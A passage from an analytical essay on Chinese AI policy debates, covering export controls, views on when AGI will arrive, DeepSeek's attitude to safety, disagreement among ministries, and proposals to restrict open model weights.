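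Beijing's response to a new American rule will provide another test. In November the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement of such controls, along with an end to some approved chip sales, would widen America's advantage over China in computing power from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. The final export catalogue should be stricter than the draft if Beijing tends to answer restrictions with restrictions, whereas the automatic licence for open releases should remain if it uses openness to make up for missing chips.

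### Do people disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive?

In an interview with Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Sheehan says Americans tend to judge each new development by whether it brings human-level AI closer, while China's leaders look at the evidence without assuming that it does. They see AI mainly as a technology that can improve many industries. This may help explain why American warnings have had less effect in Beijing, but a difference between the two countries doesn't explain why people within China disagree.

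Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect artificial general intelligence to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine software that suddenly improves itself. Qian links this difference to each country's resources, since China is strong in manufacturing and short of chips. If that's right, beliefs about timing partly reflect economic circumstances and aren't a separate explanation for the disagreements.

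DeepSeek is the clearest example of a developer that takes such AI seriously but doesn't want to slow down. Liang is committed to building artificial general intelligence, and Gao Xi, a research engineer at the company, wants it as soon as possible. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who expect American companies to solve the hard safety and security problems first, and plan to build on the results. Someone who believes this could expect powerful AI soon and still feel little need to slow down.

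Confidence in the state can have the same effect. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. These measures wouldn't stop copies of an open model on servers abroad.

Beliefs explain more of the disagreement among scientists. Gao Wen and Andrew Yao are both eminent computer scientists at state institutions, yet Gao calls development paramount and Yao signed a call to ban superintelligence. Their employers' interests don't clearly explain the difference. Gao's laboratory develops AI, but so does Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped write red lines for dangerous models. The two men may disagree about how likely a disaster is, or whether people would notice the danger in time. No public source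 compares their forecasts, so this is only a guess.

The public record may also hide some of the disagreement. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, attributes the quiet debate to "control, not consent". If some of the most worried people are keeping quiet, beliefs could explain more of the disagreement than published statements suggest.

### One undecided leadership, or different jobs?

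China's leaders say they don't have to choose between safety and development. In a speech at Davos reported by AI Safety in China, Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of science and technology, compared the two to driving on a highway, where drivers can't accelerate with confidence if they can't rely on the brakes. Webster accepts that the leadership wants both but thinks that the two can conflict and that the leadership hasn't yet decided how to balance them. If so, ministries might be arguing because the question is still open, and might stop once the leadership settles it.

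MOFCOM's explanation of the October draft supports Webster's account over the idea of a simple split between ministries. Asked why it had listed AI technologies, MOFCOM said its two main reasons were to keep AI safe and under human control and to encourage open source, so a single ministry was pursuing both aims.

Much of the apparent disagreement may also be a division of labour. The foreign ministry criticises American proposals, the CAC regulates chatbots, the NDRC spreads AI through the economy, and scientists discuss catastrophic risks with foreigners. They could all be doing their jobs without disagreeing about policy. The structure of the China AI Safety and Development Association offers some support for this. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a coalition that let the government promote several institutions without choosing between them. But those institutions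 had overlapping claims to expertise, which suggests competition as much as a planned division of work.

A division of labour could explain why officials dismissed Amodei's essay while others in the policy community were privately interested in slowing down. It doesn't explain why the CAC published a strict draft in 2023 and then had to soften it, or why Alibaba's managers and engineers argued over their own models. Webster's account fits more of the evidence, though outsiders would need internal documents to be confident that the ministries weren't following an agreed plan.

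### Who has the most influence?

The Party leadership can overrule everyone else, and the ministries write the rules. Below them, companies have had more visible influence than safety researchers. MOFCOM says it listened to the main companies before publishing the October draft, which was more permissive toward open releases than the ideas reported in July. Companies can show officials how many customers they might lose under a rule, while safety researchers often have to argue from a disaster that hasn't happened.

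Lee thinks the people who work on frontier risks have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries. Geopolitechs likewise argues that academic debates have had limited influence on recent policy. Scholars had more success with the 2023 rules, when large companies were on their side.

The three-tier proposal for open models is a more ambiguous case. Jamestown attributes it to Chen Bing of Nankai University, who also wanted export controls on the middle tier. The October draft also treats technologies differently according to their sensitivity, and MOFCOM says its easier licensing for some exports reflects a graded approach. Chen may have influenced the ministry. But officials were already working on the draft in the first half of the year, so he may have been developing an idea circulating in government.

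Huang Li, another scholar, wants to ban developers from publishing weights that could help make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. A major state research fund supported the work. Taken literally, the rule on vulnerabilities would cover GLM-5.3 and probably most models that are good at programming. MOFCOM's draft is much more lenient towards models that find vulnerabilities.
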